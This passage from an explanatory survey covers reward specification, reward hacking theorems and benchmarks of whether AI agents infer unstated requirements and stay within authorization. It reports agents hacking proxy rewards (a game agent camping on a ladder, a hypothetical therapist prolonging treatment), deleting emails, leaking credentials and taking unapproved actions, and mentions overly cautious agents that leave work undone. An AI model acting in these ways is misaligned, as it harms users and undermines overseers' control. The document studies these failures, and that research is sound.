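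*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses the opposite case, in which the agent must choose a different action in each of two states. The paper considers three ways of specifying a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of states and actions that an agent might go through. It proves that each way can specify tasks that no Markov reward captures. A more familiar example from the paper is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position.

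Adding memory to the state solves the problem. If we split the second junction into two states, "arrived after turning left" and "arrived after turning right", we can give a reward of 1 for repeating the earlier turn and 0 for everything else. Both uniform routes then earn γ and both mixed routes earn nothing. The reward machines described earlier add this kind of memory. Abel and colleagues set aside rewards that depend on the agent's whole history, partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast that such rewards are hard to learn from.

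The theorem is therefore mostly a warning about what the state has to contain. If the manager adds, "Put both meetings on the same day, Monday or Tuesday," a reward calculated from the calendar can express her instruction, because the calendar records which day the first meeting is on. For "Don't email anyone twice," the state must also include a record of sent messages.

Abel and colleagues also looked at how often the problem arises. For each setting, usually with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and ran an algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward if one exists. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward. Sets were less likely to have one when their policies were less alike, which fits the junction example, where the two acceptable routes have no turn in common. But people don't choose instructions at random from lists of policies,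 so we can't use these experiments to estimate how often an ordinary command has this problem.

They also found that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that suits both. This makes it harder to write a reward before knowing where the agent will work. In their example, the action that keeps the agent in place in one environment moves it in the other.

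The main theorem largely doesn't affect language models, because developers usually reward a whole reply, and a model's input, which serves as its "state", already contains the history.

### When a goal reduces to a reward

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single number. This is called the reward hypothesis. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treated a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between gambles that lead to one history or another. Such preferences match a Markov reward, with a discount that may differ from step to step, if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

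- **Completeness.** Of any two gambles, at least one is as good as the other.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** A preference for A over B survives if a coin toss might replace either of them with the same third option, C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
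- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step.

The first four axioms come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they let us give every history a number for its worth. We could then define the reward for a step as the amount it adds to that number, but this amount might depend on everything that happened before, a dependence the fifth axiom removes.

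The instruction "Take the same turn at both junctions" breaks the fifth axiom. After a left turn, left is better than right, and after a right turn, right is better. Under the axiom, the first turn can only multiply the difference in value between the two options by a factor between 0 and 1, which can shrink the difference, even to nothing, but can't reverse it.

Some requests for caution break it too. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. If its owner cares enough about keeping the total steady, the agent should choose the opposite of the first number, so it has to remember that number. Adding the number to the state solves the problem, as it did for the robot.

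The manager can violate continuity by saying, "Never touch my medical appointment, whatever you gain by it." Let A be an afternoon with only the appointment, B one with the appointment and a meeting, and C one from which the agent has deleted the appointment. Continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B. If she rejects any chance of C, however small, no such gamble exists. She probably doesn't mean "never" this strictly, since letting any software edit her calendar carries some risk to the appointment. In that case, a large finite penalty for deleting the appointment would work well enough.

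A limit on an average can break independence. Suppose she says, "Free as much time as you can, but keep cancellation fees to £10 on average." Option A frees one hour and costs nothing. Option B frees three hours but costs £20, which is over the limit, so A is better. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent carries out its chosen option or does nothing. On average, A then frees half an hour at no cost, while B frees an hour and a half for £10, which is within the limit, so B is now better. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that maximizing one quantity within a limit on another doesn't always reduce to maximizing a single reward.

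Completeness may fail when a command involves several aims. Bowling and colleagues imagine an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Its owner may have no view on how many minutes a given risk is worth, which is different from thinking two options equally good.

Companies often set average spending limits, and employees can follow them whether or not the limits satisfy the independence axiom. A defender of the reward hypothesis could argue that preferences which break these axioms are irrational, but that would be a strange reason for an assistant to disregard a command.

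### When it is safe to increase a proxy

Even if a suitable reward exists, the person may write a different one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a system can safely increase a proxy instead of the true reward. They call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals under the two rewards. If a pair is unhackable, a change of policy that raises one total never lowers the other.

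Their main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an "open set", which roughly means that some policy in the set remains in it after any small enough change to its probabilities. The set of all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random, meets this condition. The theorem states that if a proxy and the true reward are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same value, then they rank all the policies in exactly the same order.

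Suppose the proxy for the Friday command is minus the number of entries left on the calendar that afternoon. With invented numbers for what each outcome is worth to the manager, the agent's options look like this:

| What the agent does | Proxy | Worth to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3 | 0 |
| Moves both meetings, tells both colleagues, keeps the medical appointment | −1 | 10 |
| Silently deletes all three entries | 0 | −20 |

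Silent deletion has the best proxy score but is the worst outcome for her. We could try to fix this with a proxy that scores the careful outcome 1 and the other two 0. If the agent must choose one of the three rows, this proxy is safe because it never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. It only fails to distinguish doing nothing from deleting everything.

The new proxy stops being safe once the agent can choose methods with uncertain results. For example, a hasty method might move the meetings properly half the time and delete everything the other half. Its expected proxy score is 0.5, higher than the 0 for doing nothing, but its expected value to the manager is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so the manager would be better off if the agent did nothing.

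Changing the score for doing nothing helps only if the new score is exactly right. Suppose doing nothing scores v, while the careful outcome still scores 1 and deletion 0. A method that succeeds with probability p and otherwise deletes everything has a proxy score of p. It is worth 30p − 20 to the manager, so for her it beats doing nothing only if p is above 2/3. If v is 0.6, a method with p = 0.65 scores higher than doing nothing but is worse for her. If v is 0.7, a method with p = 0.68 scores lower than doing nothing but is better for her. Only v = 2/3 avoids every such reversal, and the proxy is then her own valuation on a different scale. Skalse and colleagues' general proof relies on the same fact, that a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards for the situations it leads to.

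They also proved that when the set of policies is finite, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward but still gives some policies higher scores than others. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. Rewarding the robot only for the attic and bedroom is unhackable, provided that each policy either always cleans a given room or never does. Rewarding it only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic would then score higher than cleaning both other rooms.

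Skalse and colleagues recognize that the theorem is easy to overstate. A proxy is hackable if moving from one policy to another could raise the proxy score while lowering the true one, but training may never reach those policies. In experiments they cite by other researchers, five of nine hand-made proxies led to hacking. Their definition also counts harmless reversals, such as a dishwashing robot that could score badly on dishes because it was solving climate change instead. Still, ignoring policies with low proxy scores doesn't avoid the result, which also holds for the policies scoring within any fixed distance of the best.

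*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition that starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. An agent that fell from 10 to 8 in the manager's terms would not be hacking if the base policy was worth 5. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting a proxy rules out hacking in this sense. This guarantee is weaker than unhackability but more realistic to achieve.

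The theorem applies to training a language model with a reward model, since the language model is a stochastic policy and the reward model is a proxy. But the true reward here is what people want from replies, not the manager's command. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them to find a policy that people check before release.

The risk can continue after training in systems that pick the highest-scoring of several answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a proof that reward hacking is inevitable when systems optimize a proxy at this stage. It also presents a way to limit the hacking by calibrating how strongly the system selects for high scores.

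### Rewarding the means as well as the end

For the manager, an empty afternoon is only a means to finishing her report. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies what happens when a reward gives credit for the means as well as the end. We can adapt its central example, which has three states, to the manager's work.

An ordinary day is worth 0. After each ordinary day, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the agent clears the next day for a report. A cleared day is worth −1, because she has to postpone meetings. The agent can then either send her the figures she needs or clear another day. If it sends the figures, she finishes the report the next day, which is worth 20, and ordinary days resume.

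If the agent always sends the figures, the cycle takes 102 days on average: 100 ordinary days, one cleared day and one day when she finishes the report. The average worth is (20 − 1)/102, or about 0.19 a day. If it keeps clearing days once it has started, the average is −1, the worst possible result.

Now suppose someone sets the reward for a cleared day at +1, because cleared days lead to reports. Sending the figures earns (20 + 1)/102, or about 0.21 a day, while clearing every day earns 1 a day. An agent that maximizes this reward never sends the figures, although the reward for a finished report is still twenty times that for a cleared day.

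Marklund and colleagues describe such a reward as a mixture:

(1 − β) × true reward + β × value

The value of a state is the reward a person can expect from it onwards, so a cleared day has a high value. In this three-state environment, even a slight mixture provably leads to the worst possible result if the final reward is large enough and the wait between opportunities long enough.

Learning the reward from people's choices can produce the same error. A rater who prefers one reply to another has probably thought about what each would lead to, but the usual method assumes that she judged only the rewards in what she saw. Marklund and colleagues proved that if raters compare single steps from the same state, and unlimited comparisons link all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. Every useful step then counts as an end in itself. With longer sequences, the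 method learns a mixture of reward and value.

They cite a 2018 case in which other researchers trained agents to play Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward gave it credit for climbing, so it stayed on the top rung. They also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. If it is rewarded whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, it may keep arranging one-minute successes, because a cured patient would leave and the rewards would stop.

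These theorems about severe misalignment cover only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues accept that a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of this kind. They expect similar misalignment where the end is hard to reach again and the means is easy to repeat. A model that answers one request and stops has little chance to repeat anything, so the problem seems more serious for agents that work on long tasks, especially if their training rewards each sign of progress.

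### Treating the stated objective as evidence

An agent is vulnerable to all these mistakes if it treats the objective it received as the definition of what someone wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that it should instead treat the objective as evidence of what they want. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that she expects to drive over grass and dirt. She doesn't think of lava, so none of her test maps contain any. A reward that penalized lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so the robot can't conclude from her reward that she doesn't mind if it drives into lava.

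The method uses Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in the light of evidence:

P(true reward | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the prior, the probability before the agent sees the stated reward. For the middle term, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward that leads to behaviour she truly wants in the situations she has in mind. They compare this with Grice's account of how hearers work out what a speaker means.

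Suppose someone wrote the Friday objective, "minimize the entries left on the calendar", after trying it on calendars that contained only meetings. Before seeing it, the agent gives a probability of 0.7 to the hypothesis that the manager wants to keep medical appointments, and 0.3 to the hypothesis that anything may go. The test calendars had no medical appointments, so both hypotheses predict the stated objective equally well. If each gives it a probability of 0.4, then

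P(keep | objective) = (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.7

The posterior, the probability after the evidence, equals the prior. The posterior would change if the designer had seen a dentist's appointment on a test calendar and still written an objective that deleted it. If the probability of that objective under "keep" were only 0.1, the posterior would fall to 0.07/0.19, or about 0.37.

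The agent still has to decide what to do. Suppose keeping the appointment scores 0, and deleting it scores −20 if she wanted it and +5 if she didn't. If the probability that she wanted it is 0.7, deletion has an expected score of 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 5 = −12.5, so the agent should keep it. An agent that maximizes the expected score would delete the appointment only if that probability fell below 0.2.

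Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more cautious rule. Their agent drew a sample of possible true rewards from the posterior and planned for the worst of them. Such an agent keeps the appointment even if the probability that she wants it is only 0.1, as long as the sample includes that hypothesis. In simulated worlds where lava appeared only after the design stage, this agent avoided it much better than one that took the stated reward literally. It also did so when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector, though every method did worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on familiar types of ground.

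Planning for the worst also makes an agent avoid good things it hasn't seen before, such as an unexpected pot of gold. A cautious calendar agent might refuse to move anything unfamiliar and leave the afternoon full. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested that the agent should ask follow-up questions when it is uncertain. With the numbers above, a reliable answer is worth 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 to the agent, because there is a 30% chance that she will let it delete the appointment and gain 5. The agent should ask if the value lost by interrupting her is less than 1.5.

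### Assistance games and where the prior comes from

An assistance game builds such exchanges into the problem. A person and a machine act in the same environment and share one reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine learns about the reward from what the person says and does, and the person can choose words and actions that make the reward easier to learn. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others introduced the idea in 2016.

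*AssistanceZero* (2025) contrasts this with training on human ratings, which gives a model little incentive to ask questions or hedge when it is unsure what the user wants. In an assistance game, the machine's score depends on the true reward rather than the person's feedback, so deceiving the person into giving good ratings doesn't raise the score. People rated the resulting assistant as considerably more helpful than one trained by imitation and nearly as helpful as a human expert.

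To solve the game, the machine needs a model of how people behave, and if that model is wrong, it can draw wrong conclusions from accurate evidence. If it assumes that the manager always mentions anything important, it will treat her silence about the doctor as permission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a related weakness in inverse reward design, which assumes a fairly simple pattern of errors and may not work for people who consistently make the same mistake.

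The prior is harder to justify. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the usual formal assumption that both players know it. A real agent isn't given the number 0.7, and that number alone determined the result of the Friday calculation, because the evidence didn't distinguish the hypotheses. Kripke's sceptic likewise relied on evidence that didn't distinguish plus from quus. Someone who uses Bayes' rule can give quus a very low prior, but then needs a reason for it.

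The prior can also leave out the truth. If the agent assigns zero probability to a calendar entry being a jury summons, no evidence will change that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their method can't work well unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Writing a prior that covers everything a person might care about could be nearly as hard as writing the reward correctly.

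The range of rewards an agent considers possible can exclude whole kinds of command. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the true reward as unknown to the agent and too complex to write down exactly, but assumes it depends only on outcomes. If an outcome is only the final state of the calendar, no such reward can express "ask my colleagues before you move anything", because the calendar may look the same whether or not the agent asked.

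The prior could come from a language model, whose training text contains a great deal about what people usually want from doctors, meetings and free afternoons, including many things that nobody would think to put in a formula. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts assistance games to agents built on language models. It represents the user's possible intents as sentences instead of weights in a reward formula, and uses a prompted language model to simulate how a user with each intent would respond. The agent can then estimate whether a question is worth asking. Representing intents as sentences makes it much easier to include hypotheses like "she wants to keep her appointment", but the results depend on how closely the simulated user resembles the real one.

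An ordinary language model doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but it may behave somewhat as if it did, because training has exposed it to people who ask when they are unsure and make sensible assumptions when they aren't. The evidence for this is mixed. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), three models asked more questions when their estimates of what the user meant were more spread out, but those estimates were too weak a signal to trigger a question reliably. Such a model might estimate that the manager probably wants to keep her medical appointment and still delete it without asking.

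## Controlled tests of whether systems do what was meant

A system may correctly estimate what someone wants and still do something else, so researchers also test what it does. They give it a command whose intent they have fixed in advance and compare the result with that intent. These tests measure understanding in the ability-based sense, but they differ in what the system has to understand: the words of the command, requirements nobody stated, the limits of what the person has permitted, or the habits of one speaker. Most of the tests report no human scores, so it is unclear how well a human assistant would have done with the same commands.

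An early experiment raised doubts about whether models used the meaning of their instructions. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021), Webson and Pavlick trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They put the training examples into templates that contained a sensible instruction, an irrelevant sentence, or an instruction for a different task, such as judging whether one sentence paraphrases the other or whether its sentiment is positive. The models learned about as well from irrelevant templates and mildly misleading ones, like the paraphrase question, as from sensible ones. When the models had between 8 and 128 examples to learn from, only the templates furthest from the real task made them significantly worse.

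Webson and Pavlick expected a person who understood the instructions to do better with the sensible ones. That is plausible, but a person who had already seen a hundred worked examples might ignore an odd instruction too.

Developers have since trained models much more heavily on requests and replies, and newer tests leave little doubt that the content of an instruction affects what models do. For example, stating every requirement of a coding task can raise a model's success rate by more than 50 percentage points. These tests don't repeat the 2021 experiment, because they give an agent a single request and no labelled examples to learn from instead. But they have shifted attention to the harder problem of what a model does about requirements an instruction leaves out.

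### Doing too little

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner tells a coding agent, "Add a retry module to pay again." The shop's request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the response got lost. An agent that builds exactly what the owner asked for will charge customers twice. She needs the shop to charge each order once, but she didn't mention it because she doesn't know what is in the logs.

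Liu and colleagues built TiGanEval, a set of 64 tasks of this kind, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each task has five requirements that a program can check. An agent can discover all five by reading the project's records, running its code or doing small experiments. The opening instruction covers none of the five in 39% of the tasks, one of them in 50% and two in 11%.

The researchers ran each model in three conditions:

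- **Literal.** The agent receives the incomplete instruction, and a prompt tells it to treat that instruction as the complete specification and infer nothing more.
- **Partial.** The agent receives the same instruction, but the prompt tells it to treat the instruction as evidence, inspect the project and ask when necessary.
- **Full.** The prompt is the same as in Partial, but the instruction states all the requirements.

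The table gives results for four of the models on their first attempt. The first number in each cell is the score, the average percentage of requirements met. The second is the success rate, the percentage of tasks in which the model met all five.

| Model | Literal | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.9 / 3.1 | 48.8 / 10.9 | 88.8 / 64.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 34.7 / 3.1 | 68.8 / 21.9 | 92.2 / 75.0 |
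| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 47.5 / 10.9 | 69.4 / 28.1 | 94.1 / 81.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 41.6 / 9.4 | 58.4 / 10.9 | 93.1 / 78.1 |

Liu and colleagues tested eight frontier models, none of them a Claude or Gemini model. All eight scored 53 to 67 points lower on success when the instruction was partial than they did in Full. Treating the instruction as evidence still helped, since they scored 16 to 34 points higher in Partial than in Literal.

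The drop in success rate looks especially large because a model succeeds only if it meets every requirement. A model that independently met each of five requirements 90% of the time would meet all five 59% of the time. If it met each one half the time, it would meet all five only 3% of the time. Measured by score, the eight models lost between 23.4 and 42.5 points. That is still a large drop, but a model that met three of the five requirements had worked out much that it hadn't been told.

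In the Partial condition, agents could submit their work up to four times. After each failure, a simulated owner saw one consequence, such as an order charged twice, and wrote a new message about it. The frontier models fixed 45% of the reported problems in the next submission and another 15% in the one after that. They left the other 40% unfixed in both submissions, although the same models met 84% of the requirements behind those problems when the full instruction stated them. Most often, an agent repaired the reported case without finding the rule behind it. For example, it might prevent a duplicate charge on the order in the complaint but not on similar orders.

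Asking agents to plan first didn't help either. Of the three models Liu and colleagues tested this way, one succeeded as often as it did without planning and two succeeded less often. The agents tended to stop exploring too early and then carry out a plan that covered only part of the task.

The researchers also audited 100 failed attempts from the Partial condition, drawn from the eight frontier models and four smaller ones. In 72, the agent had mishandled evidence about the requirements:

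- In 25, it replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own.
- In 21, a test it ran printed the violation, but the agent never fixed the problem.
- In 11, it repaired the reported case and left the rule behind it unmet.
- In 10, it followed a mistaken belief of the owner's that the records contradicted.
- In 5, it never ran the test that would have settled the matter.

In 4 of the other attempts, the agent broke something that had worked. In the last 24, it got stuck in a loop, ran out of room or otherwise broke down, and 14 of these came from the smaller models. In the 21 cases with a printed violation, the agent had the relevant fact in its input and didn't use it, so giving such an agent access to more records probably wouldn't help much.

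TiGanEval tests whether an agent can work out what a job requires. That includes more than the owner meant, because she had never thought about duplicate charges. Human experts checked that the evidence in each project determined every requirement, but the main results include no human engineers, so we don't know how well a competent contractor would do with such thin instructions. Liu and colleagues also found missing requirements in more than half of the real coding sessions they sampled, so the problem is realistic.

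An agent can also produce the right result without having found the missing information. *EA-Bench* (Wan, Xu and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "Return the shirt I bought last week" after buying several things. An agent that picks one may happen to pick correctly. Wan and colleagues made 169 variants of 63 office and data tasks by removing facts, adding distracting ones or making two statements conflict. On the easier tasks, these changes lowered the accuracy of nine models by 5.3 to 24.5 points. Of the remaining successes, 22.7% were ungrounded, meaning that the agent had not obtained the information it needed to know its answer was right, so its success was at least partly coincidence. This measure separates grounded successes from lucky ones better than a plain success rate does, but it also lacks a comparison with people, who guess too.

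### Doing too much

Agents also do things nobody asked for. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user, Emily, who asks an agent to look through her work inbox and suggest messages to archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some emails. Emily finds that the archived threads were unimportant and the deleted emails were promotions, but she never gave the agent permission to delete anything.

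Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authorization and, to measure this behaviour, turned them into 286 tasks called AuthorizationBench, partly by moving a case into another field or changing what was at stake. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of specific actions the agent is not authorized to take. In one task, the user lets the agent consult a forum about a programming error but not post there. An agent that posts a reply containing sensitive code, then reports the correct fix, has completed the task but exceeded its authorization. The researchers left such actions technically possible because an agent may be able to delete a file without having permission to do so.

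One study tested four models in 6,864 runs, using two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. The agents went beyond their authorization in 19.2% of the runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort level and harness.

Of the runs in which the agent completed its task, 19.1% included an unauthorized action, and combinations that completed more tasks were not reliably safer. The rate was nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%), which suggests that insufficient reasoning isn't the main problem. For example, an agent that takes its goal to be a tidy inbox can use extra reasoning to find more things to tidy.

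Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of tasks that differed in one respect. In 87 pairs, one version contained malicious text with orders to exceed the agent's authorization or misleading claims about what was authorized, while the other contained only ordinary situational pressure. Agents exceeded their authorization more often under the ordinary pressure, in 23.5% of runs against 17.6%. In another 91 pairs, the unauthorized action directly harmed someone's safety or privacy in one version but not in the other. Agents took the action in 17.9% of runs with harm and 20.8% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training may teach agents to avoid harm more than to stay within their authorization. The first comparison fits this idea, but the second gives it little support.

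The results don't support the researchers' claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authorization in one of them. The researchers derived every task from a case in which an agent had already overstepped, then added a pressure that might lead another agent to do the same. Ordinary requests may involve much less pressure to overstep. On the other hand, the test misses any unauthorized action that isn't on its list. Two people reviewed a sample of the tasks, but the main results don't show how often human assistants would overstep in the same situations.

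Work on coding agents has found similar behaviour. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) introduced a test that gives agents harmless requests they could complete without exceeding their scope. An agent is overeager if it also takes actions that seem reasonable for the goal but that the user never approved. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarizes results from a test of this kind with 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Anthropic's Claude Code was overeager in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated what it was authorized to do, and in 17.1% without that statement. Agents whose software let them proceed freely also took more unrequested actions than one that had to ask before continuing.

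The survey suggests that Claude Code was reacting to a sentence about scope instead of inferring its limits from the task. That may be right, but obeying an explicit limit is hardly a fault, and a statement that brings the rate to zero is useful to anyone who can write one. Removing the statement may also change what the user has authorized. If nobody has told an agent to leave old log files alone, deleting them less clearly exceeds its authority.

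*SNARE* (2026) reports overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks across 20 pairings of agents and models. In one data-migration task, all four pairings shown leaked production credentials, which they could have referred to without revealing. *SNARE* designed its scenarios to bring out such behaviour and kept those that passed checks on how well they distinguished between agents. A more tempting set would have produced a higher overall rate, so the similar 19.2% in AuthorizationBench doesn't establish one in five as a natural rate of overstepping.

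### When to infer, and when to ask

An agent gets credit in TiGanEval for meeting requirements that nobody stated, but fails in AuthorizationBench if it takes an action that nobody permitted. Training agents only to meet unstated requirements might make them take more unpermitted actions. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped least of the four models in AuthorizationBench, at about 15%, and had the second-lowest Partial score of the eight frontier models in TiGanEval. This fits the idea that initiative and restraint conflict, but one model is very weak evidence.

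The two demands are often compatible. The retry module the shop owner asked for must charge each order only once, and an agent can meet that requirement by reading the logs and writing a better module. If the agent also finds old duplicate charges in the logs and refunds them, it may be doing exactly what the owner would want, but it is spending her money in a way she hasn't approved. As a rough rule, an agent may infer requirements for the work someone gave it, but it shouldn't infer permission for further work.

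This rule is difficult to apply to the Friday command. Writing to the two colleagues affects other people, but it is part of moving their meetings. Writing to the clinic to move the medical appointment is the same kind of action, but it goes further than the manager would expect. The agent has to know what people normally count as part of moving a meeting.

Guessing correctly what someone wants isn't enough either. Emily's agent guessed her preferences well, since it deleted only emails she didn't need. But it lacked her permission, which depends on what she has said or agreed to. An assistant who had sorted her inbox for years might reasonably delete promotions without asking, because Emily would have let her do so before.

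The agent can often resolve the conflict by asking. In AuthorizationBench, agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped their authorization in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. But the researchers didn't randomly assign agents to ask, so asking may not have caused the difference. An agent that asks may already have noticed the limit, and some tasks may make the limit so obvious that agents both ask about it and respect it. The simulated user also always answered and refused any proposal outside the authorization, while a busy person might approve one without reading it.

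A clarifying question helps when the user has the missing information. *AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts instructions for phone agents into four levels of clarity, using a McDonald's order as an example. A detailed instruction gives every step in the app. A standard one specifies the order, down to the medium Coke Zero without ice, and leaves the steps to the agent. An incomplete one asks only for a Filet-O-Fish meal, and an ambiguous one asks for "a hamburger meal". The agent can carry out the standard instruction by planning the steps itself. The incomplete and ambiguous instructions leave out the customer's preferences, so the agent has to ask unless it has some record of them.

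In TiGanEval, the missing facts are in the project, and the owner doesn't know them. The agent could ask her whether the shop should ever charge an order twice, and she would certainly say no, but it would have to read the logs to know to ask. So an agent does better to look for facts in the records first and save its questions for preferences and permission.

People also get tired of questions, and *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) includes this in a test called Drift-Bench++. The simulated user starts with limited patience. Each question uses some of it, and proposing a solution that the user rejects uses more. When too little patience is left for another question, the agent has to act on what it knows. The user may also change her mind, sometimes because a question made her reconsider, without fully stating the change. Better interaction consistently helped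 agents, but they remained far below the level they could reach with complete and accurate information about what the user wanted.

### Reading the speaker

How much an agent should ask also depends on the person. Some people leave out only what a listener can easily supply, while others leave out important details. In Grice's account, hearers assume the speaker is cooperating but can withdraw an inference that turns out to be wrong. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this with a particular speaker.

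The model had to build structures from coloured blocks by giving their coordinates. An instruction might ask for three blue blocks in a row and then for "two blocks" beside them, without giving a colour. The natural inference is that these are also blue. This kind of inference was always right with a speaker called Pragmatic Pia, but with another, Literal Lisa, it was right for only 4 of her 12 incomplete instructions. Lisa's complete instructions were reliable, so a good builder would still trust what she stated but stop relying on what she seemed to imply. The model saw the correct structure after each attempt, so it could learn how the two speakers differed.

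In one experiment, the three models rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and all gave lower ratings to incomplete instructions from Lisa than to those from Pia. The gap was 0.6 for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. With complete instructions, the speaker made no difference, and all three built more than 95% of the structures correctly. GPT-5.1 and Gemini had therefore learned something about Lisa and kept it separate from what her words literally meant.

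In the other experiment, they could ask one question per instruction. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10 and a question cost 5. If a guess is right with probability p, it earns on average

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

A question earns 10 − 5 = 5 if the model then builds correctly, so asking is better whenever p is below 0.75. With Pia, p is 1 and there is no reason to ask. With Lisa, p is 1/3 and a guess loses 3.3 points on average. A model that had learned their habits would ask Lisa about all 12 incomplete instructions and Pia about none. The models asked as follows:

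| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1 behaved almost ideally with Pia, and Gemini did so with Lisa, but neither changed its behaviour to suit the speaker. GPT-5.1's confidence ratings had fallen furthest with Lisa in one experiment, yet it never asked her anything in the other. Both speakers left things out equally often, but Lisa's omissions were harder to fill in. When Bila and colleagues asked the models to compare the two speakers, the models wrongly said that Lisa left things out more often.

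People took part in an earlier version of this test, and their confidence changed with the speaker more than any model's did. They could also type questions, although nobody answered. Half of them asked at least one, and those who did asked on 37.1% of Lisa's trials and 27.5% of Pia's. People therefore distinguished the speakers somewhat better than the models did. Asking didn't lose them points or bring any benefit, so the experiment can't show how well they would have played the models' game. The three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

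An agent that works for the same manager every week needs to learn how often she forgets to mention a fixed appointment before it treats her silence as permission to move an appointment.

### Simulated users and model judges

In most of these tests, a language model plays the person giving the command. This makes it easy to repeat a conversation thousands of times, but the result depends on how well the model plays the part. In TiGanEval, GPT-5.6 Terra played the shop owner and was also one of the models tested. Liu and colleagues had it regenerate 30 of its messages five times each and checked the results by hand. In 96% of cases, the message contained exactly what the owner could have observed, so the simulator rarely revealed the answer. Real shop owners may complain differently, for example by blaming the wrong thing, contradicting themselves or not replying.

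Simulated users probably make asking the user look more effective than it is, because they are always available and consistent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their AuthorizationBench paper that people tire of confirming things and that the way an agent words a request can influence the answer. An agent could ask, "Shall I finish tidying up?" and the user could say yes without meaning to let it delete anything.

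Models often judge the results as well. In AuthorizationBench, Claude Opus 5.5 decided whether each run had overstepped. A person labelled 100 runs without seeing its decisions and agreed with it on 97 of them. An error rate of that size could shift the overall figure of 19.2% by a few points, but couldn't bring it close to zero. It matters more for small differences between models, particularly since one of the four models tested was also a Claude model. In EA-Bench, GPT-5.5 both played the user and judged the documents agents produced, so a misreading of the task could affect both roles.

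Comparisons within a test are more trustworthy than its absolute rates. The Partial and Full conditions of TiGanEval use the same projects and checks, so an artificial project affects both. The difference between their results is good evidence that these models depend heavily on what the instruction states, even if its exact size would change with other tasks.

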